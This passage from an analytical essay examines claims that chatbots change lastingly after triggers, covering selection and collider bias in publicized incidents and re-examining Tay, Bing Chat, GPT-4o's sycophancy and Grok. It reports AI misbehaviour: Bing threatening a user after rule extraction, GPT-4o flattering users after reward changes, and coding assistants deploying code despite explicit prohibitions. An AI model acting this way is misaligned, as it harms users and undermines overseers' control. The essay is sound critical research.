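Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the agents that posted first on a theme had a timing score, and four scored agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time, or (1 − 0.153)⁴. The keywords were also broad. "Existence" counted towards consciousness and "humans are" towards hostility, so the first match may have had little to do with the posts that became famous. The first consciousness post in Li's data, for example, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

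### Weaknesses in the timing measure

Li had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, so the study relies on the shutdown to validate the timing measure. Li gives two accounts of which agents returned first. In one, irregular agents did, making up 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours. In the other, regular agents resumed posting before human operators re-engaged, which Li uses to explain why 47.9% of authors scored as autonomous between February 3 and 6. The percentages cover different periods and could both be correct, but the accounts contradict each other. Li treats both as support for the measure, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

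The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the timestamps in the methods section run from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is about 68 hours. A start on February 1, the date given in one passage of the introduction, would fit the 44-hour figure.

A shutdown of either 44 or 68 hours could distort the scores. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, giving 20 equal intervals, and is then cut off for 68 hours. Its CoV rises from 0 to about 1.9, well inside the human-influenced range. A 44-hour gap would raise it to about 1.4. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If the gap was left in, it could help explain why the autonomous share was only 15.3% over the full period but 39.3% between February 7 and 10, although shorter windows can make agents look more regular for other reasons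 too.

An agent can look irregular without any interruption, because it decides at each visit whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier visits, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on fewer than three quarters of its visits will therefore have a CoV above 0.5 even if no human intervenes.

The measure can also classify accounts as autonomous when they aren't. Agents in the autonomous range posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat allows only about six visits. Some may have posted several times per visit, though that would normally make their intervals uneven. Others may have been simple scripts that a person set to post on a timer.

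Timing had almost no association with other signs of human influence, namely promotional language, signs of a completed task and exaggerated talk of being an AI (Cramér's V = 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Li concludes that content and timing reflect different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but the same result would appear if timing didn't reflect human influence at all. The timing measure does have some support, because when Li grouped posts by meaning, those from irregular accounts were concentrated in spam and promotion.

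The declines after the restart are weak evidence because fads fade even when nobody withdraws support. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million Moltbook posts over eight months. Ten-hour-old posts received new comments at about a tenth the rate of one-hour-old posts, a decline similar to Twitter's. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. These figures are for individual posts and the whole site, not for topics, but they make loss of interest a serious alternative explanation.

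Li's own table of themes supports the same conclusion. Talk of "my human", which Moltbook's instructions had encouraged, declined more than did three of the four themes Li attributed to people. Li suggests the shutdown temporarily disrupted those instructions. Talk of secret languages declined least, even though Stewart had found specific evidence of marketing and fabrication for that theme.

Even a perfect timing measure would show only when someone intervened, not who supplied the ideas. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some give the agent more freedom than others. If an owner configured an agent to preach, it would post a sermon every four hours and still count as autonomous. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the volume of activity makes direct human control of individual interactions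 implausible. That is a good argument against people typing every post, but a weaker one against scripts. In the researchers' data, spam bots flooded only 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about half of all stored comments.

Stewart's tracing of individual posts is therefore better evidence about the famous screenshots than Li's percentages. People probably drove much of what went viral, but the 54.8% figure measures irregular posting, not the share of agents under human control.

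### Genuine posts about invented events

A post that an agent wrote by itself can also describe something that never happened. Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, quotes a user whose agent posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place. An agent's own account is therefore not enough to establish what triggered a change in its behavior. If an agent writes that it stopped trusting people after its owner threatened to delete it, an investigator still needs separate evidence that the owner made the threat.

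Some anecdotes do have outside confirmation. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* doubted one agent's story until a commenter on Moltbook pointed to a Reddit post by the agent's owner confirming it, which turned out to exist. However, an agent could have copied its story from such a public post.

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the models behind Moltbook's agents had finished training and weren't learning from what they read there. Any lasting change from contact with other agents would therefore have had to be stored in an agent's context or files. Kahn also describes how one post about robot consciousness enters the context of every agent that reads it and prompts more posts like it. A wave of similar posts may thus be many brief reactions to the same text.

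Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes looking for causes and effects outside the forum. If an agent complains about a frustrating project, one can check whether the project is really going badly and whether the agent avoids similar work later. If a Moltbook religion forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath, an owner could compare a follower's work logs from before and after its conversion to see whether it stopped using tools in its ordinary job that day. If the agent kept working as usual, the conversion was probably role-play. If it stopped using tools every Sabbath, and did so only after joining the religion, that would be drift, even if its first sermon had been a joke.

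## What selection does to conclusions about triggers

A collection of complete, genuine transcripts could still mislead researchers about what triggers drift. If some triggers make better stories than others, those triggers will appear too often in the collection.

### What a list of cases can measure

For a single conversation, T is the trigger it contains, D is a lasting shift in the chatbot's behaviour, and S is the event that the conversation becomes public. P(A | B) is the probability of A among conversations where B is true.

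Judging whether a trigger is dangerous requires P(D | T), the risk of a lasting shift in conversations that contain the trigger. A list of publicized shifts gives P(T | D, S), which is how common each trigger is among the shifts that became public. Adding cases to the list makes this second estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure the risk. Similarly, a list of fatal accidents contains far more drivers than parachutists, but this doesn't show that driving is more dangerous than parachuting.

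Bayes' rule shows what the mix depends on. For a trigger *a*,

P(T = a | D, S) = P(T = a | D) × P(S | T = a, D) ÷ P(S | D)

The last term is the same for every trigger, so it cancels when we divide the result for *a* by the result for another trigger, *b*:

P(T = a | D, S) ÷ P(T = b | D, S) = [P(T = a | D) ÷ P(T = b | D)] × [P(S | T = a, D) ÷ P(S | T = b, D)]

The ratio of two triggers among publicized shifts equals their ratio among all shifts, multiplied by the ratio of how likely their shifts are to become public. Even the ratio among all shifts doesn't measure the triggers' relative risk, because it also depends on how many conversations contain each trigger.

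Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations. Of these, 100,000 contain an emotional confrontation and 2 million are long, routine work sessions. In each group, one conversation in 1,000 leads to a lasting shift.

| | Emotional confrontation | Long routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Lasting shifts | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a shift becomes public | 5% | 0.05% |
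| Publicized shifts | 5 | 1 |
| Publicized shifts per million conversations | 50 | 0.5 |

Routine work causes 20 times as many shifts as confrontation, but the public sees five shifts from confrontation and one from routine work. The formula gives the same 5-to-1 ratio, since (100 ÷ 2,000) × (5% ÷ 0.05%) = 5.

Confrontations are much rarer than work sessions, but dividing each count by the number of conversations of that type makes the error worse. The risks are equal, yet confrontation now looks 100 times as risky (50 against 0.5 per million) because the counts include only the cases that became public.

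One publicized work session is also only the average. The chance that none of the 2,000 shifts in work sessions becomes public is about 37%, or (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰. Every known case of drift would then involve a confrontation, and an observer might conclude that confrontation was the only cause.

A hundredfold difference in publicity is plausible, since four threefold preferences on the path from conversation to headline multiply to a factor of 81. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also describes biases that multiply across six stages, from detecting a harm to deciding whether it fits a database's scope.

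The example also assumes that every publicized shift is real. If one in 1,000 of the 99,900 confrontations without a shift led to a post that wrongly claimed one, there would be about 100 mistaken posts alongside the five correct ones. Even a low rate of false claims can therefore produce more mistaken posts than correct ones, because conversations without a shift are far more common.

The formula also works for comparisons over time, if *a* and *b* stand for two months. For example, the 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found could have come from people using agents twice as much and becoming 2.45 times as likely to post a convincing incident, with no change in the risk per use. These figures are made up, and others would fit. Publicity can also fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that individual incidents may attract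 less coverage once AI becomes routine.

### Records that include ordinary conversations

Some collections, such as an archive of share links, might also contain conversations in which nothing lasting happened. Researchers can then compare how often shifts occur with and without a trigger, but this may not remove the bias. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that selection can distort associations as well as estimates of how common something is, although people often assume that it leaves associations mostly intact.

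The reason is collider bias, which arises when two things both affect whether a case enters the sample. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly related among the school's pupils, because a pupil who is poor at sport probably got in for academic ability. In publicized conversations, the trigger and the shift correspond to the two abilities.

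For two triggers and two outcomes, the size of the bias has an exact formula. Write T = 1 for a confrontation and T = 0 for routine work, and D = 1 for a lasting shift and D = 0 for none. Let s₁₀ be the chance that a conversation with T = 1 and D = 0 enters the record, and define s₁₁, s₀₁ and s₀₀ in the same way. The odds of a shift are the number of conversations with one divided by the number without, and the odds ratio divides the odds after confrontation by the odds after routine work. If N₁₁ conversations have T = 1 and D = 1, the record will contain about N₁₁ × s₁₁ of them, and likewise for the other three groups. Putting these counts into the odds ratio gives

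observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) ÷ (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) proves this relation, which statisticians had long known, and works out when the direction of the bias is predictable. The table applies the relation to the invented example, where the true odds ratio is 1.

| Chance of entering the record | Trigger and shift act separately | The combination stands out | Either one is enough |
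|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation, shift (s₁₁) | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Confrontation, no shift (s₁₀) | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Routine work, shift (s₀₁) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Routine work, no shift (s₀₀) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Observed odds ratio | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

The bias cancels when a confrontation multiplies the chance of publicity by the same factor whether or not a shift follows. In the column where trigger and shift act separately, that factor is 100 in both cases. The record would contain about 5 shifts and 999 non-shifts after confrontation, and 1 shift and 200 non-shifts after routine work, so the odds of a shift are about 1 to 200 in both. The bias also cancels if publicity depends only on the trigger or only on the shift.

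Even then, about 0.5% of the conversations in the record contain a shift, five times the true rate of 0.1%. The cancellation also applies only to odds ratios. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a risk ratio, which compares probabilities instead of odds, can remain biased under the same conditions if the trigger has a real effect.

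A list containing only shifts gives the right mix of triggers only if shifts are equally likely to become public whatever triggered them. It has no conversations without shifts to compare against, so it can't reveal whether confrontational conversations are more likely to become public in general.

Selection makes confrontation look more dangerous than it is when a confrontation followed by a shift is especially likely to be published. This seems a likely pattern for claims of drift, because "I shouted at it and it has never been the same" is a better story than a quarrel that changed nothing or a change that came from nowhere. In the example, if shifts after a confrontation are ten times as publishable as the two separate effects would predict, that is enough to produce an association of 10 where none exists.

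The bias can also run the other way. If people post any confrontation and any lasting shift equally readily, confrontation seems to protect the chatbot from shifting, because most confrontations in the record were posted for the confrontation itself, whether or not a shift followed. Griffith and colleagues describe the same effect in a simplified account of early COVID-19 testing in the UK. Suppose only frontline health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care were tested. Health workers would then appear to have milder disease than the others tested, even if their work exposed them to more virus and made them sicker on average.

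Jiang and Ding show that the general pattern of selection can be enough to determine the direction of the bias. If the trigger and the shift each make publicity more likely and do not reinforce each other, the observed odds ratio can't exceed the true one, so a positive association in such a record would, if anything, be an underestimate. Anyone relying on this result would have to argue that the trigger and the shift together attract no extra publicity, which is hard to believe of stories about chatbots.

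Selection can link a trigger to a shift even if neither makes a conversation more likely to be posted. Hobbyists who enjoy provoking chatbots may post more, and so, for other reasons, may people who have the long sessions in which behaviour shifts. A collection drawn from keen posters could then show a link between provocation and shifts. This bias is hard to correct. Researchers sometimes give more weight to the kinds of case that selection has made scarce, but Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that the correction will be inadequate if the weights ignore how the trigger and the outcome combine.

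An association that changes from sample to sample is one warning sign of selection bias. Griffith and colleagues describe a study of a COVID-19 symptom app in which users of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report an infection. An earlier, smaller dataset from the app had given an odds ratio above four. Among people who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. If shutdown talk predicted drift in posts on X but not in complaints to customer support, that would be a reason to suspect selection bias.

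Even a record free of selection would not settle whether confrontations cause chatbots to shift. People argue with chatbots that have started behaving badly, so a confrontation may follow the shift it supposedly triggered. A screenshot that begins with the argument doesn't show which came first.

### Peaks that look permanent

Publicity also affects conclusions about how long a change lasted. Users tend to stop and post when the chatbot produces its most extreme reply, so readers see the peak of the episode and can easily mistake it for a lasting change in the chatbot's behavior.

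Chance alone can produce an extreme reply. Suppose a chatbot's warmth varies from reply to reply around a fixed average, following a normal distribution. The coldest of 100 independent replies will be about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, and the next reply will be no colder than usual, on average. A user who stops at the coldest reply and posts it has recorded a large fall in warmth from a chatbot that did not change. Real replies aren't independent, because the model reads its own earlier messages. A cold spell may therefore continue for several turns and look even more like a lasting change, though a new conversation may end it.

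Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event of interest. A screenshot is censored because it doesn't show when the chatbot's behaviour stopped. The same screenshot could come from a chatbot that recovered within a minute or one that stayed hostile for a month.

Hardly anyone follows up, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose that 1,000 people post a hostile reply from a chatbot, and that the hostility soon fades in 900 cases and persists in 100. Half of the people with a persistent problem post again to say so, but only 2% of the others report that the chatbot is back to normal. The public would see 50 reports of persistence and 18 of recovery. About 74% of the follow-ups would describe a lasting change, although only 10% of the original cases involved one.

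Slow changes rarely produce a single moment that people would screenshot, and they also fit poorly into incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew its cases from two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them also requires the event to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that such records probably undercount.

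Records of this kind will favour sudden triggers as well as sudden changes. If every entry has to be an event, anyone looking for its cause will tend to find another event just before it, such as an insult or a threat of deletion. A gradual cause, such as the length of a session, is harder to spot because it doesn't happen at one moment. Yet the models that Ding and colleagues tested changed their manner in long coding sessions without any particular event triggering the change.

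### Why a billion users guarantee strange cases

Even a very rare episode is almost certain to happen at least once if enough people use a product. If an episode has probability *p* in each of *N* independent conversations, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small.

Suppose a billion people each have one conversation a day, and each conversation has a one in 100 million chance of producing a certain bizarre episode. The episode will happen about ten times a day, and the chance of a day without one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. If 1% of these episodes become public, readers will hear of a new one about every ten days. An episode ten times rarer would still happen once a day on average, and the chance of a whole week without one would be about 0.09%.

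Conversations are not fully independent, because they share models and settings and people copy prompts from one another. This dependence makes episodes arrive in clusters, with longer gaps between clusters, but doesn't change the average number of episodes.

Coincidences between a trigger and a shift are far more common than one in 100 million. In the invented figures used earlier, 1% of conversations contain a confrontation. If the chatbot's behaviour shifts in one conversation in 1,000, regardless of what happens in it, then a billion conversations a day will include 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10,000 with both a confrontation and a shift, even though confrontation has no effect. If only one in 10,000 of those became public, there would still be a new story each day about a chatbot that changed after a confrontation.

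A viral story about a chatbot shifting after a user confronts it would appear whether or not confrontation causes shifts, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about whether it does. A very large number of such stories could be stronger evidence, but only for someone who knew roughly how many to expect from coincidence and publicity alone.

Rare failures can still matter, though. If a genuine transcript shows an agent doing something dangerous, a company running a billion conversations a day can't dismiss it because it happens only once in 100 million conversations. That rate would produce about ten cases a day, which may be far too many for a severe harm.

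### What one case or a cluster can establish

One authentic case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, even if selection has made that case unrepresentative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their incidents "real-world proofs of existence", meaning that at least some models behave in the reported ways in at least some circumstances outside a laboratory.

An authentic screenshot of a threat proves only that the chatbot produced the threat. To prove that drift is possible, the record must also include the chatbot's earlier behaviour and show that the change persisted. Proving that a particular trigger can cause drift usually requires a comparison with similar conversations that lack the trigger, which in practice means rerunning the conversation without it.

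A single case can sometimes show the mechanism. Anthropic traced forgetfulness in Claude Code sessions to a specific bug, and didn't need to survey other sessions to show that the bug could cause the problem. A saved memory or an edited instruction file could provide similarly direct evidence if an investigator can remove it and the behaviour then returns to normal.

A cluster of cases can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed many attempts by coding assistants to deploy code to live systems despite explicit prohibitions. They suggest that models specialised in coding might acquire an implicit goal of producing code, but acknowledge that such misbehaviour can also come from misunderstanding or forgetting instructions. The cases can't establish which explanation is right, but they can help experimenters choose what to test.

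Drug regulators have long used reports of suspected side effects to find risks worth investigating. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a unified system for these reports. Its older systems had handled about 6 million a year. The agency acknowledges the reports' limitations but values them because clusters might reveal previously unknown risks. According to a disclaimer on the new system's dashboard, which Fiscus (2026) quotes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the data alone cannot establish event rates, show changes in them or compare products. It is sensible to treat clusters of chatbot incidents the same way, as reasons to investigate.

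*Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, describes notoriety bias, in which publicity about a known side effect prompts more reports of it. A cluster of chatbot reports therefore deserves more attention if the reports came before the first famous story, or if they share a mundane detail that people are unlikely to invent or copy, such as the same version number or the same hour-long idle period.

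### Putting a bound on the bias

Researchers who can't remove selection bias can sometimes show that it is too small to explain a result. Smith and VanderWeele (2018) developed a method for this in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* and illustrated it with Zika. After a Zika outbreak in northeast Brazil, more babies were born with microcephaly, an unusually small head. The first case-control study, which compared affected babies with others, found an odds ratio of 73.1 linking Zika to microcephaly. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, so selection might have inflated this figure.

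The method imagines an unmeasured factor U, such as access to medical care, that links selection to the outcome. Four numbers describe its strength:

- *a* is the largest ratio between the outcome risks at different levels of U among exposed people, and *b* is the same ratio among unexposed people.
- *c* is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among selected than unselected exposed people.
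- *d* is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among unselected than selected unexposed people.

Selection can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

B = [*ac* ÷ (*a* + *c* − 1)] × [*bd* ÷ (*b* + *d* − 1)]

For Zika, Smith and VanderWeele tried *a* = *b* = 2, *c* = 1.7 and *d* = 1.5. These values give B = 1.51, so the true ratio would still be at least 73.1 ÷ 1.51, or about 48. (For a rare outcome such as microcephaly, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly the same.)

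They also calculated how strong U would have to be to explain away a result completely. If all four numbers are equal, each must be at least √R + √(R − √R), where R is the observed risk ratio. If the outcome is more common among selected than unselected cases in both the exposed and unexposed groups, only *a* and *c* matter, and if they are equal, each must be at least R + √(R × (R − 1)).

| Observed risk ratio | Strength needed from all four numbers | Strength needed if selected cases have higher risk in both groups |
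|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 19.5 |
| 73.1 | 16.6 | 146 |

Smith and VanderWeele consider factors of 16.6 rare in epidemiology, especially for differences in people's behaviour, and conclude that selection doesn't explain the Zika result. But with chatbots, a striking reply could easily make a conversation a hundred times as likely to get publicity, and striking replies may be far more common in conversations with a lasting shift. An observed risk ratio of 10 in an archive of posted conversations could therefore be entirely due to selection.

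The method also can't start from a list of shifts alone, because every conversation on the list contains a shift. The observed risk is therefore 100% for every trigger, and the observed ratio is always 1. A researcher who knows how many conversations contain each trigger can still calculate a cruder bound. In the invented example, dividing publicized shifts by conversations made confrontation look 100 times as risky. If the researcher could show that shifts after confrontation were at most 20 times as likely to become public, the true risk ratio would be at least 100 ÷ 20 = 5. With an upper limit of 81, the minimum would fall to about 1.2, and with a limit of 100, publicity could explain the whole effect.

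Smith and VanderWeele's bound deals only with selection. It assumes that researchers have measured the outcome correctly and accounted for common causes of the trigger and the shift. There is little reason to make either assumption about viral incidents. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to selection, unmeasured common causes and misclassified outcomes together, but each added bias requires further assumptions about its strength.

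Another approach is to try several plausible versions of the missing data. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, did this for COVID-19 patients with chronic lung disease. Among hospital patients, the odds of death were 1.07 times as high for users of steroid inhalers as for users of inhalers without steroids, before adjusting for other differences. The researchers then corrected this ratio for severely ill people who never reached hospital. When they doubled the assumed odds of death among the missing steroid users, the corrected ratio rose to 1.28, and when they halved those odds, it fell to 0.81. Both results were compatible with no effect.

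Bokern and colleagues had to estimate only the number of unrecorded survivors, because registries had recorded the deaths outside hospital. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable count of the chatbot conversations that shifted but never became public. A researcher can still try different publicity ratios, but if the plausible range runs from 1 to 100, the corrected answer will usually be just as uncertain.

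## Five well-known cases re-examined

Publicity ratios apply to collections of cases. A single famous incident raises simpler questions: what supposedly triggered the change, what lasting change people claimed, where that change could be stored, what the full record shows, and what else could explain it. For Tay, Bing Chat, GPT-4o, Grok and the matplotlib agent, someone has published more than the original screenshots, such as a company's explanation, a search of the chatbot's posts or a statement from the person running it. Most viral incidents lack such material, so these five should be among the easiest to resolve.

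### Tay, March 2016

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter and two messaging services. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day Tay had praised Hitler and called feminism a cancer, and Microsoft took it offline. The usual account is that Tay was harmless until users corrupted it.

The drift claim is that abusive users triggered a lasting change in Tay, which adopted their views. That change would have to be stored in Tay's weights or in a collection of phrases it had picked up. This is more plausible for Tay than for most chatbots, since Microsoft described it as a system that learned from its conversations.

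The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) checked the story against more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets. Many of the nastiest were copies of users' own words, because anyone could make Tay post a message by telling it to "repeat after me". The screenshots were also drawn from a large output. Tay posted more than once a second on average, so even a thousand offensive tweets would have been only about 1% of the total.

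Russell Thomas, on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), worked out when the copying began. Users of the message board 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and provoked it more or less at random for the next few hours. Thomas found that this amused them but didn't poison the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. If this timeline is right, the command had more effect within minutes than the earlier abuse had in hours.

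Thomas at first claimed that the command did lasting damage because Tay added the repeated text to its language system and could then reuse the phrases with other people. That would have been drift. He withdrew the claim in an update because, after some searching, he had found no evidence that Tay used the text again. The original paragraph is still on the page above the correction, so anyone who quotes that paragraph alone will spread a claim he has withdrawn.

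His search doesn't prove that Tay learned nothing. He doesn't say how many tweets he checked, he had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft had started deleting the most offensive tweets by the morning after the launch. But showing that Tay did learn would take a clear example of later reuse, and nobody has produced one.

Users didn't dictate all of Tay's odd replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found a cached copy of the thread and confirmed that the user hadn't asked Tay to repeat anything. He thought the sentence looked like an ordinary mistake by software that combines words from a large body of text. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, so Tay may have been able to produce such a sentence from the start.

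Thomas couldn't tell whether other supposedly unprompted tweets had been requested. Business Insider had reported that only some of the offensive tweets were copies, but its pictures seemed to come from the trolls' own posts, which could easily have left out the request.

Tay's opinions were inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and also announced "i love feminism now". The Verge suspected that some of the abuse was influencing Tay but saw no coherent ideology. Such contradictions could come from varied training data or from varied users, so they don't show which was responsible. A better test would be whether Tay used a phrase with people who had never typed it, but only after other users had taught it the phrase. Microsoft had the messages and timestamps needed to check this.

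Thomas also quotes a software developer whose own chatbot became racist a day or two after the developer switched it on. The developer reportedly used logs to trace the change to one particularly abusive person, then left the bot running instead of resetting it, to see whether it would recover. A few months later it was much less racist but still made the occasional racist remark. The anecdote is second-hand, from an online comment, and the account of the bot's behaviour over those months relies on the developer's own observation. Even so, this little-known case comes closer to showing lasting change through use than anything published about Tay.

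### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, to a limited group in February 2023. Users soon posted conversations in which it insulted them, despaired or made threats, sometimes under its internal codename, Sydney. Many people concluded that provocation had brought out a hostile personality, and in some conversations the chatbot seemed to remember its critics. Hostility and memory are separate issues, because a chatbot can turn hostile during a conversation without remembering anything afterwards.

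Microsoft's own posts partly support the first claim. *The new Bing & Edge*, about the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that didn't suit its intended tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes reflected the user's tone.

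Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. It also told users to clear the context at the end of each session. Only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but this figure doesn't measure how many went wrong. In a later post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" and noted that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. Microsoft said it soon raised the session limit to 6 turns and added a setting for the tone of replies.

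By April, Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift" (*The new Bing*, 2023), a term that fits drift arising from a conversation's context. The mechanism is plausible, since a hostile exchange would stay in the context and could influence the next reply. But Microsoft published no comparison of long and short sessions, and it was changing the product daily, so any improvement after the limits could have had other causes.

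Long sessions can't explain every famous example. Willison (2023) collected several in *Bing*, including one in which a user asked Bing to recall their previous session. Bing replied that it could, then displayed an empty box. In the screenshots, Bing was expressing distress after the user's third message, so a five-turn limit would not have prevented this.

The best-known threat probably came even earlier in its conversation. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student, had persuaded Bing to reveal a list of its rules. He later asked for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing replied that its rules were more important, but that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing". One of the leaked rules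 limited that introduction to the beginning of a conversation, so if Bing was following the rule, this was its first reply. The wording of the question explains the threat better than a long argument does, since von Hagen had asked Bing to choose between its rules and his safety.

Willison decided that the strangest screenshots were probably real because they resembled other reports, including those of a writer he trusted, and because the Reddit user behind one of them had an ordinary comment history. These are sensible reasons, though a careful faker would copy the style of screenshots that people already believed.

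The claim about memory is weaker. The empty box suggests that Bing had no access to the earlier session, whatever it had told the user. Bing did have information about von Hagen's leak, but the screenshot shows that it searched the web for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat" before answering, and then mentioned his recent tweet about the rules. Microsoft's description of the system confirms that the top search results went into the model's input together with the conversation and the company's own instructions.

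A public post, not a change in the model, had therefore outlasted the first session. Anyone who asked Bing about von Hagen could have set off the same search. A persistence check could then give a false positive, because the behaviour would appear in new sessions and on other people's accounts. To rule out the web as the source, an investigator would have to repeat the question with search switched off.

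Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points to a complaint on a Microsoft forum dated November 23, 2022, more than two months before the launch. A user in India described the same arguing and rudeness, along with an obsession with a fictional battle. One complaint can't show how common the behaviour was, but it does show that the press coverage and pranks of February 2023 didn't create it. Willison guessed from the leaked rules that Microsoft had relied too heavily on written instructions, including one to be "entertaining and engaging", and had not given Bing the training from human feedback that ChatGPT had received.

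Publicity may still have affected later models. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which Bing's chatbot, Sydney, declared its love for him. In a 2024 article excerpted by Longreads, he reported that for months readers had sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile to him. When asked how it felt about Roose "these days", a version of Meta's Llama 3 wrote a rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose". Roose inferred that the models had learned from the coverage to associate him with the end of Sydney.

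This could well be right, since companies train models on web text and the coverage was extensive. But readers had little reason to send him a bland answer, and the question put to Llama 3 invited an emotional one. Even if the inference is correct, Bing itself didn't drift, because the change came from developers at other companies training new models on text about it.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

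In late April 2025, ChatGPT became strikingly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. No single trigger became famous, but users could easily find something in their own chats to blame. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. If one in 1,000 of them (an invented figure) had confided a personal problem that week, 500,000 people would have had reason to think that doing so had changed how the chatbot treated them.

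The real cause of the flattery was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, without announcing it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week would have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again.

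The change was mainly in the weights. During this kind of training, a model writes replies, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

Users' combined ratings therefore helped change the model, but the developer still made the change. No one person's praise or confession would have been enough to cause it, and it affected people who had never rated a reply.

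OpenAI had seen saved memory make flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account doesn't mention removing memories saved during those days, so some users could still have received slightly more flattery after the old model returned. Nobody has shown that this happened.

Users who complained publicly were right about the fault, which OpenAI's tests had missed. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off", but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it. The company later thanked the people who had spoken up. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

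The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. The complaints came disproportionately from people who disliked the change, so they couldn't be used to measure its size. They could still alert OpenAI to a change in the default model, which the company was able to confirm. OpenAI's explanation is also fairly credible because the company admits in it that it overruled its own testers.

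### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok replies to people publicly on X, so outsiders can notice a change in its behaviour within hours. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. The answers had already suggested a cause of this kind, because when the same subject appears in replies to many people who didn't mention it, the most likely source is something all their conversations share.

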